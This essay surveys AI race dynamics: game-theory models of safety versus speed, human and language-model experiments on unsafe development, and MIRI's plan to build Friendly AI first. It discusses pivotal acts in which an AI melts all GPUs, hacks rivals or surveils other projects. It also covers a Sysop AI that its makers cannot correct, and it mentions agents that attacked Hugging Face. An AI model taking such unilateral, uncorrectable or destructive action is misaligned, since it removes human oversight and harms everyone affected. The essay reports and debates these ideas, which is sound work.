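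Safety starts to spread only at a threshold higher than 33%, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose that a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, with each amount multiplied by v(1 − p). Safety therefore spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78% at the same speed (v = 1.5).

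Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe practices spread. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this range. Above it, developers choose safety without being told to, while below it, they say, forcing safety on developers would do more harm than good. With more than two developers, the upper boundary rises and the range where safety spreads without regulation disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins.

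If the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more than speed, and the chance of being caught becomes the main deterrent. The authors warn that heavy monitoring in this case can suppress risks worth taking.

Their case against regulating low risks does not extend to existential risk. They measure welfare as the developers' average gain, and the most a developer can lose is what it has earned. They checked that the result for a near prize still holds when rivals share the setback, but they did not count the effects on people outside the race. A head start may be worth a 30% chance of losing one's profits, but not a 30% chance of ending civilisation.

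The model also lets every developer compete with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead uses networks in which a few firms have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became rarer for almost all combinations of speed and risk, and the need for regulation shrank. Networks in which every firm had the same number of connections made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms, which is encouraging for anyone with influence over one large developer.

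### A catastrophe that spares nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers would not stop, however large the danger, if the catastrophe hits winners and losers alike.

Suppose that two rivals can each deploy an AGI at a cost of 10. There is a 50% chance that the AGI is safe, in which case whoever deploys it first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose 100. The expected payoff from deploying first is 50 − 50 − 10 = −10, while the expected payoff from letting the rival deploy is −50. A developer that expects its rival to deploy therefore does better by deploying first, even though both would be better off, with a payoff of 0, if neither deployed.

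In general, let V be the value of the AGI, D the loss from a catastrophe, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and I the cost of deployment. The first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it covers every AGI worth between 20 and 120. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 1,020. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which rivals deploy against their own interest, without deterring them. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where waiting keeps both sides alive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

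The developers who worry most about safety may be the most eager to deploy first. A developer that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If D is 100 and the developer puts its own AGI's chance of being safe at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the extra incentive is worth 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the developer would be willing to deploy an AGI with no commercial value. A larger D would make it even more eager. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees it in the reasons that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given for competing.

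The premium can be justified, since one developer may be safer than another. But if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong. The calculation also compares going first only with the rival going first, and omits the possibility that both wait.

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is to make developers deposit money before deployment, which they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make each developer act in the joint interest of both rivals. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other change is to share the prize, and in the example the loser would need about 45% of it. Tan also expects a survivable accident to slow the race only if it leads governments to make changes like these. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of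 its training after the Hugging Face attack fits that expectation.

The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk whatever the developer does. Tan states this assumption explicitly and describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, or gave it time to make its system safer, the catastrophe would no longer count equally against both choices, and its size would affect the decision again.

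*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that countries are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. It would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. States that put survival first should therefore want an agreement to hold back.

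Whether an agreement lasts depends partly on how soon one side notices the other cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this with a few quantities. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side detects cheating at once, the cheater has about an even chance of winning and expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, less than the 1 it would get by keeping the agreement. If it can build up a lead in secret and win 80% of the time, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 and has a reason to cheat.

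Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which states may choose to pause out of self-interest. A leading state and a lagging one each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause, where a pause means maximum safety at the price of speed. Four quantities determine the result:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, from none to winner-takes-all;
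- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win;
- the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence.

Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the expected loss from that risk is only 0.15 times the value of a safe win. If losing control is ten times as bad, the expected loss is 1.5 times the value of a safe win, more than any victory could make up for. The four quantities determine which of four situations the states end up in.

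| Situation | Leader | Laggard | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe so costly that racing gains them nothing |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the leader does | Both prefer a joint pause but are afraid of pausing alone |
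| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader is confident and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |

A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The effect of doubt fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers that do not ask exactly this question, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until people can build it safely. Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concludes that racing is not always the best strategy but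 leaves open whether today's conditions favour a pause.

The model does help show where people disagree about policy. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, applied it to Amodei's pacing proposal in The New Indian Express in September 2026. Sinha reads the proposal as a plan for Subversion, since Amodei expects China to keep racing and wants to hold it back by restricting its chips. According to Sinha, a laggard in the model stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, so sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more than cutting off chips. Sinha also quotes Donald Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins". In the model, a government that believes this gives the winner the largest possible advantage, which leaves the least room for any agreement.

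Rivals sometimes pause in Roussel and colleagues' model but never in Tan's, mainly because rivals in Tan's model cannot influence each other by holding back. Experiments can provide some evidence about whether real competitors respond to each other's restraint.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. A winner who had played unsafe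 could then lose everything, with a probability equal to their share of unsafe rounds multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept their earnings from the rounds.

The table shows the average number of points for players who never change course, in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
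|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to do the same as the rival, as in a trust dilemma. Two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones.

Of the people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered two predictions, and both failed. People did not play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Nor did their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, predict how often they played unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it played unsafe more than the other two. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the statistics beside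 it agree with the rest of the text.)

The clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. If a player had just played safe and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of that player choosing unsafe next by about 1.8. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, has weaker support. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each step ahead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind were more likely to take the risk. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves. For players who had just played unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed. The researchers call all these analyses exploratory and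 warn that they do not show cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

If people do mainly copy their rivals, one developer's restraint can influence another, contrary to Tan's assumption. Carelessness can spread in the same way. Still, the experiment gives only limited support to the theory behind it. An evolutionary version of the game, in which developers reliably imitate success, predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98% at the 60% risk level to about 2% at the 90% level, but people showed no such drop. A model that assumes people choose with a lot of random variation matched the data better.

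### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each model played both companies, and they compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the seventh model, fell between the other two Gemini models.

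| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The human players differed widely from one another, while most models stuck to a narrow range of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Claude Sonnet 5, like the human players, responded mostly to the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano responded mostly to the gap between the players.

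Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five companies, using two of the models. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model showed the steady rise with extra competitors that the theory would suggest. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so these races don't isolate the effect of extra competitors. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the researchers told it to be fairly tolerant of risk, however, the pattern reversed.

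Instructions affected how the models played more than anything in the game did. Changing a sentence in the prompt from the most cautious description of a company's executive to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that relied on AI agents for decisions of this kind could get almost any answer by changing how it described itself to them.

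It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. More capable models would probably do better, but a low rate of unsafe choices in this game is still poor evidence that a model would favour caution at a real company. Both researchers behind the experiment with people also worked on this one, so it does not independently confirm their earlier findings.

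### What the games leave out

In the laboratory races, a catastrophe could hurt only the player who caused it. Losers kept their earnings even if the winner had a disaster, so the experiments could not test whether people would keep racing when a disaster would hurt everyone. The players were also volunteers competing for small sums. They could not talk, sign agreements or inspect each other, and no regulator oversaw them.

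All these games assume that safety slows a developer down by a fixed amount. Some precautions also save time by preventing accidents, so the games overstate the pressure to skip them.

The games are probably too optimistic in letting most of their players know the risk. The instructions in the experiments gave the maximum risk, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' game know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster. Real developers have to guess, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even those trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The winner of a real race may therefore be the developer that was most mistaken about the risk, much as Shulman expected in the 2011 discussion.

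Players in these games also have few ways to change the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns to the experiment, to test whether any of these measures can stop unsafe play before it spreads from one player to the other.

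## Building safe AI before anyone else

If careless developers will not slow down, a careful group can try to build advanced AI first. In the 2000s, the Singularity Institute planned for a small team to work out how to make an AI reliably benevolent, build one, and rely on it to protect the world from the AIs that less careful people would build later. Yudkowsky called such a system a Friendly AI.

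### The Institute's reasoning

Yudkowsky made the case for building safe AI first in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), written while the Institute still wanted to speed up AI. Of the three policies he compared, he preferred trusting the most advanced projects, since they would probably have the brightest researchers. He expected regulation to fail because lawmakers would demand crude features, such as unbreakable rules, and no court could check whether programmers had understood the problem.

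Another proposal was relinquishment, in which humanity would give up dangerous technologies altogether. Yudkowsky replied that "we" could not relinquish anything, because humanity does not act as one. He argued that computers would keep improving, so AI would come within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of small factions, and finally of a lone programmer.

He favoured what he called selective support, which means choosing the technology you want and speeding it up. A campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass the law, whereas a research project can make some progress with its first few supporters.

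Yudkowsky also thought that fear distorted people's comparisons. Suppose one policy carries a 20% risk of extinction, while another offers a 5% chance of avoiding the risk entirely and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second policy's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, but it may sound better because it offers a chance of complete safety. This comparison assumes that trying to stop AI makes the eventual AI much more dangerous. On a mailing list at about the same time, in *Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky asked an opponent to explain why slowing down would reduce the risk, in as much detail as he had explained why it would increase it.

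His explanation was that faster computers let less skilled people build an AI but do not make it easier to give the AI good aims. He thought the skill needed to build an AI would fall every year until the best existing project had enough. The lower the requirement had fallen by then, the more likely that project would be to lack the skill to make its AI friendly. He therefore wanted a Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became fast enough for any AI at all.

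A later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by Yudkowsky (2008), sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one group refuses to take part. A permanent worldwide ban on AI is usually of this kind.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most people in some large body, such as a country's voters, and may take decades.
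- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money.

The right strategy depends on how much damage a single bad AI can do. If the damage is limited, it is enough for most AIs to be friendly, and laws can help. But there may be a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence decides what happens to everyone. Yudkowsky's example was humans, who were only slightly ahead of their relatives but ended up with all the technology. He thought sharp jumps in AI's intelligence were likely, so somebody had to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. This would be extremely hard, but it would have to succeed only once, and raising a hundred million dollars would be much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

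The chapter includes a fallback. If no sharp jump came, the Institute could switch to helping make most AIs friendly, and its earlier work would still be useful.

The plan rests on four premises:

1. Making a safe AI is not much harder than making any powerful AI.
2. A small team can outpace larger and richer ones.
3. The first safe AI can protect the world from later careless projects.
4. The world can trust the team's judgement and its use of power.

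### How much safety delays a team

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as building the rest of it. If he was right, a careless project would gain little speed by skipping that work, less than it might gain from more money or better researchers.

Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", which would slow development somewhat. The AI would count the improvements it made to itself. After, say, 50,000 improvements that its programmers had not checked, it would stop improving itself and call them. At 51,000 it would shut itself down until they arrived. Yudkowsky wanted any such delay to be short compared with the team's lead, so that no rival could overtake it.

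He made one large exception to his low estimate. If computing power became very abundant, people could produce an AI by directed evolution, searching through many candidate programs without understanding how the best one works. Friendliness might then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects competing in this way, but not a hundred. By 2011 he no longer thought that safety would take little extra effort. Today's AI is closer to the directed-evolution case than to the carefully designed system he hoped for, because developers use huge amounts of computing to train systems they do not fully understand.

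Delay can greatly reduce a careful team's chance of finishing first. Suppose four careless projects each have a 2% chance of completing a powerful AI in any given year. A careful team must solve the theory of safe AI before it starts to build, but is then as likely as any one rival to finish each year. If the theory took no time, the team would have a one-in-five chance of being first. If it took ten years, the rivals would have 40 project-years in which to finish. The chance that none of them did would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the team's chance of being first would fall to 45% of 20%, or about 9%.

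The table also includes better teams, which are 4 or 16 times as likely as any one rival to finish in a given month once they start building.

| Years spent on theory | Same speed as a rival | 4 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 9% | 22% | 36% |
| 20 | 4% | 10% | 16% |

If safety adds one year, roughly what the 2001 estimate implies for a ten-year project, the chance that a team of ordinary speed finishes first falls only from 20% to 18%. If safety requires a decade of theory, even the fastest team in the table probably loses. The numbers are invented, and they overstate the careful team's chances because they keep the rivals' chances constant. In reality, rivals attract more money and better computers as they get closer.

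### Whether a small team could win

In 2011 the Institute's Friendly AI team had two members, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Yudkowsky had spent years writing about rationality, partly to recruit more people. A critic in the discussion of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* objected that the Institute had little experience writing software and so was more likely to make mistakes. The reply was that a coding error would probably just stop the AI from working, while an error in the basic design could be catastrophic. But judging a basic design also takes experience.

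Shulman, who was sympathetic to the Institute, made a more damaging point in the same discussion. He thought the post's estimate of the value of persuading AI researchers relied on overly generous assumptions, and that many of them also exaggerated the chances of a "FAI team in a basement". If competition rewards speed over safety, it also works against the Institute's team, and if concern about safety does not give other researchers the skill to build a safe AI, it does not give the Institute's staff that skill either.

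Shulman went on to list what could make one project safer than another:

- It can slow down, or even go back, after it discovers a powerful but risky design.
- Its methods let its staff understand how the AI is likely to behave.
- Its rivals need a long time to reach the same point.

His example of a long gap was the first five nuclear powers, which built their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The first was the only nuclear power for four years. As of late 2026, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only three to seven months, and the gaps between the leading companies are even smaller.

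Another participant asked how easily a team's work would leak. Leaks help a team's rivals, but if nothing leaks, outsiders cannot judge whether the team is careful. A small group that wants a long lead therefore has to ask outsiders to trust it without seeing its work.

### Objections from Goertzel and Karnofsky

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had worked with the Institute, rejected its belief that theory had to come first. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he wrote that nobody had published a rigorous argument that an AGI without a proof of safety would probably end humanity. He expected people to learn how to give AGI good values by building and studying early, limited systems. A commenter in the 2011 discussion quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if Goertzel's company, Novamente, "should ever cross the finish line, we all die".

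Goertzel was right that researchers would learn a lot from experiments. Most of what is known about misbehaving AI comes from systems already built, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But experiments do little to address the fear behind the plan if nobody survives the first serious failure. Goertzel's own proposal for that case was close to the Institute's. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes his "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold back other AI projects until someone solved the safety problem.

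Karnofsky assessed the Institute in 2012, when he worked at GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* he declined to recommend it, partly because it had few achievements to support its ambitions. He also argued that the plan itself was dangerous. A team that gave a very powerful AI what it believed were perfect values would probably have made a mistake, and the AI would act on that mistake. He suggested building a "tool" instead, which would work out answers and show them to people, as a map program suggests a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky replied that a tool able to plan for humanity would raise many of the same problems, because people would have to know that its plans were safe to follow. Developers did begin with systems that mostly answered questions, but within a few years were turning the same kind of model into agents.

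Karnofsky's other complaint was that the Institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. Suppose the careful team has a 22% chance of finishing first, as in one cell of the table. Suppose its AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a safe AI has a 50% chance of being able to stop the other projects. The chance that the plan succeeds completely is then 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5.5%. The chance that the careful team finishes first with an unsafe AI is 11%, twice as high.

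Whether those odds are acceptable depends on what would happen without the team. If careless rivals would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, the 11% adds little danger and the 5.5% is a real gain. If the world has a fair chance of avoiding one anyway, as Karnofsky now believes, the team may do more harm than good. The plan therefore appeals most to people who are very pessimistic about everyone else.

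### Pivotal acts

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operators who run computer networks, as a way to deal with careless projects that came later. A superintelligent Friendly AI would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system, letting people live as they liked but preventing them from attacking others or creating minds to torture. Without it, he argued, a long series of good AIs would sooner or later include a bad one that overpowered its neighbours. The programmers would not impose this arrangement, and the AI would adopt it only if it concluded that doing so was best for people.

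In the mid-2010s the Institute, by then called MIRI, began to discuss a smaller goal, a limited AI that would perform one task for its operators and give humanity time to solve the rest of the problem. Its researchers called the task a "pivotal act". In 2015 *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, defined the term strictly so that people would not apply it to every useful step. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, it covers only actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Many people learned the term from context after about 2020 and use it more loosely, often to mean shutting down every rival project.

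Issa Rice's wiki page *Pivotal act* gives the standard example of such an act, in which an AI builds tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI. Its counterexample is dramatic progress in proving mathematical theorems, which would not count by itself because it is unclear how anyone could use it to end the danger. A participant in MIRI's discussions recalled suggesting that an AI could earn billions of dollars, and colleagues replying that the act had to be much bigger.

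It is hard to think of a suitable act. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that melting the GPUs would cause only a short delay, because people would start making new ones the next day. To do more, the AI would have to keep watch or change how governments behave, and for that it would need most of the power that a limited AI was supposed to do without.

Early writings also made the technical side look too easy. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to solve protein folding, or how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, would be enough to obtain nanotechnology about as fast as laboratories could make the proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, but nanotechnology of that kind did not follow. A far more capable AI might still develop it, but doing so would take more than one scientific breakthrough.

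### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that even planning to shut down other AI projects by force is harmful. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he criticised an argument for doing so that he had heard from dozens of people. He accepts its premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if careless projects continue, one of them probably will. He rejects its conclusion that the first careful group to build AGI should use it to force the others to stop. That could mean hacking their computers, destroying their hardware, turning the public against them with an automated media campaign, or threatening to do such things.

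Critch replied that the group does not have to act alone. Long before it has an AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone. He agrees that humanity should have ways to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, perhaps with devices that disable computers without hurting people, but he objects to AI companies preparing to do this to one another.

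An organisation's plan to build powerful AI first causes trouble years before the organisation can carry it out. Rivals learn of the plan from departing staff and fear for their property and even their safety. They conclude that whoever finishes first will control everyone else, so they take more risks to win. The organisation also has to hire people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, which damages its relations with outsiders and makes its members suspicious of each other. If it obtains a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI quickly, before somebody intervenes.

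*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple game to examine how such plans affect rivals. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. The developer of the first friendly AI gains more than the other, say 1 compared with 0.5. If the first friendly AI can stop all other projects, the world faces the risk from only one AI. If it cannot, and both developers race, the world faces the risk twice. The table gives the average payoffs when the rival is racing, using these illustrative numbers.

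| Risk from each AI | Can the first friendly AI stop the other project? | Race too | Hold back | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0.42 | 0.35 | Both race, and the total risk is 19% |
| 10% | Yes | 0.58 | 0.35 | Both race, and the total risk is 10% |
| 60% | No | −0.72 | −0.40 | Neither races |
| 60% | Yes | −0.30 | −0.40 | Each races if it expects the other to, and the total risk is then 60% |

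When each AI is only moderately dangerous, both developers race with or without the prospect of a pivotal act, and the act nearly halves the total risk. When each AI is very dangerous, neither developer would race without that prospect, but with it, each may race for fear that the other will get there first. Critch's objection is therefore weaker if rivals would race anyway than if they would otherwise hold back.

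Commenters on Critch's post concentrated on this point. People who advocate pivotal acts generally believe that nobody else will act in time, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help unless somebody can persuade it to act. One commenter argued that the less technical ability a group has, the more political ability it needs, and vice versa. Later events partly support Critch. The attack on Hugging Face was an unplanned demonstration of the kind he had in mind, and it led to a lawsuit and calls from AI executives for government action, but the companies were still racing in December 2026.

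### When several groups can act alone

The danger grows if several careful groups each hold a plan like this. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. When any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action that affects everybody, the group that rates the action most highly decides for all. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the benefit.

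Suppose launching a certain AI would do net harm, with a value of −1, and each group's estimate of that value has a random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single group then has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the launch worthwhile. If five groups estimate independently and any of them can launch, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten groups it is 82%. If the five instead averaged their estimates and launched only if the average was positive, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 1%.

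Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend that a group in this position should not simply act on its own judgement. It can discuss the matter with the others and pool what they know. If that isn't possible, it can treat the others' inaction as evidence that it may be wrong, or defer to what the groups would choose as a whole.

Defenders of building first can reply that advice to hold back fits cases where doing so preserves the present situation. In a race, a careful group that waits may only be letting a careless one launch instead. This is a good reason to enter the race, but a weaker reason to trust one's own conclusion that an AI is ready, which is the kind of estimate that the most optimistic group gets wrong. That conclusion is also the weak point of Tan's "saviour premium", the extra reason each developer has to go first because it believes itself the safest. Pooling evidence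 does not help much if all the groups share the same mistake, and competitors have commercial reasons to keep their evidence to themselves.

### Whether anyone should trust the team

Yudkowsky's history shows that a confident researcher can be wrong. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI proposals he had made in 1997 and realised how badly they would have turned out. He can be admired for changing his mind, but a team that had acted on those proposals would not have had the chance to change its mind.

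Dai had argued against the plan since 2004. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Dai, 2013), he noted that a Friendly AI team would need complete and correct answers to a wide range of philosophical problems, and that the record of past attempts made this very unlikely. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), he argued that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy.

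Dai's main objection is that a small team could never be confident enough to switch the AI on. Some safety problems are hard to see, and a few people working fast and in secret are unlikely to find them all. The plan was therefore either pointless, because a properly cautious team would never launch, or reckless, because the team would launch anyway. Dai compares this with cryptography, where experts have published security proofs that others found, years later, to rest on a false assumption. He would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design over years or decades, but a team in a race cannot wait for that.

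He also objects that the plan would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, which most of the world would have refused if asked. Supporters could answer that Yudkowsky intended a Friendly AI to be independent of its makers. In 2001 he wrote that it would reject any request from them that it would reject from a stranger. However, nobody could then correct the AI if its makers had got its values wrong. A limited AI that carries out one task is easier to correct, but only because it obeys its operators, so the world has to trust them.

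Some of Dai's opponents dispute whether MIRI ever meant to do this itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remembers MIRI's strategy as doing research, building a field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. He distinguishes between intending to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI to use it to end the danger. In response, Dai changed his description of the plan from "take over the world" to "world-altering". But he also cites a 2013 statement from MIRI that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI.

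The physicist Steven Byrnes offered a broader defence, partly as devil's advocate. He had always understood the argument to be that building first was a very bad plan but better than any other, so a list of its faults does not refute it. A large international project would still have to settle difficult questions about values, might miss hidden problems, and would put enormous power in a few hands. Dai would prefer to delay AI and use the time to raise, for example through embryo selection, a generation of exceptionally intelligent people who could solve the problem. Byrnes answered that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so more of them might bring the same disaster sooner. Yudkowsky had also considered enhancing human intelligence, but had put it aside mainly because he expected it to arrive too late.

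The earliest critics thought the Institute should have taken politics more seriously. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called its neglect of the political process a "fundamental error" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. In the exchange, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard replied that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate, but thought unsafe AI highly probable without regulation. The debate showed that Hibbard had no workable rule to offer and that Yudkowsky had no process by which anyone outside the team could approve or stop its work. In 2001, Yudkowsky had written that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" rarely works as a social process. He meant this as an argument against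 regulators, but it applies at least as well to a team with a superintelligence.

### Who still holds the plan

MIRI now campaigns for an international halt rather than trying to build safe AI first. In December 2020 it announced that its main line of unpublished research had "largely failed", according to a commenter's AI-compiled timeline in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. The companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, rejects building first outright. According to its page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, good intentions make no difference while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, because an AI does not simply acquire the preferences of whoever builds it.

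A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, credits MIRI with choosing a plan that failed safely. MIRI insisted on understanding the theory before building, so when it failed to develop the theory, it had built nothing dangerous. The credit is fair for MIRI's own systems, but the plan may still have done harm by inspiring others. Dai believes it did so with DeepMind and OpenAI. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks DeepMind's founders probably never expected MIRI to build an AGI. On his account, publicity about AI may have sped up the race, but MIRI's intention to win it did not.

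Goertzel is still building AGI. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* describes his system, Hyperon, which is meant to run on networks of ordinary computers with no central owner. He believes that spreading control in this way is the safest route, though he has an obvious interest in that conclusion. He criticises OpenAI for wanting the United States to stay ahead, which he regards as choosing a side in an arms race. He argues that whoever leads, everyone else will have the same abilities within months. If he is right that AGI won't need giant data centres, later projects could not be stopped by government inspection of data centres or by a pivotal act against GPUs from whoever builds AGI first.

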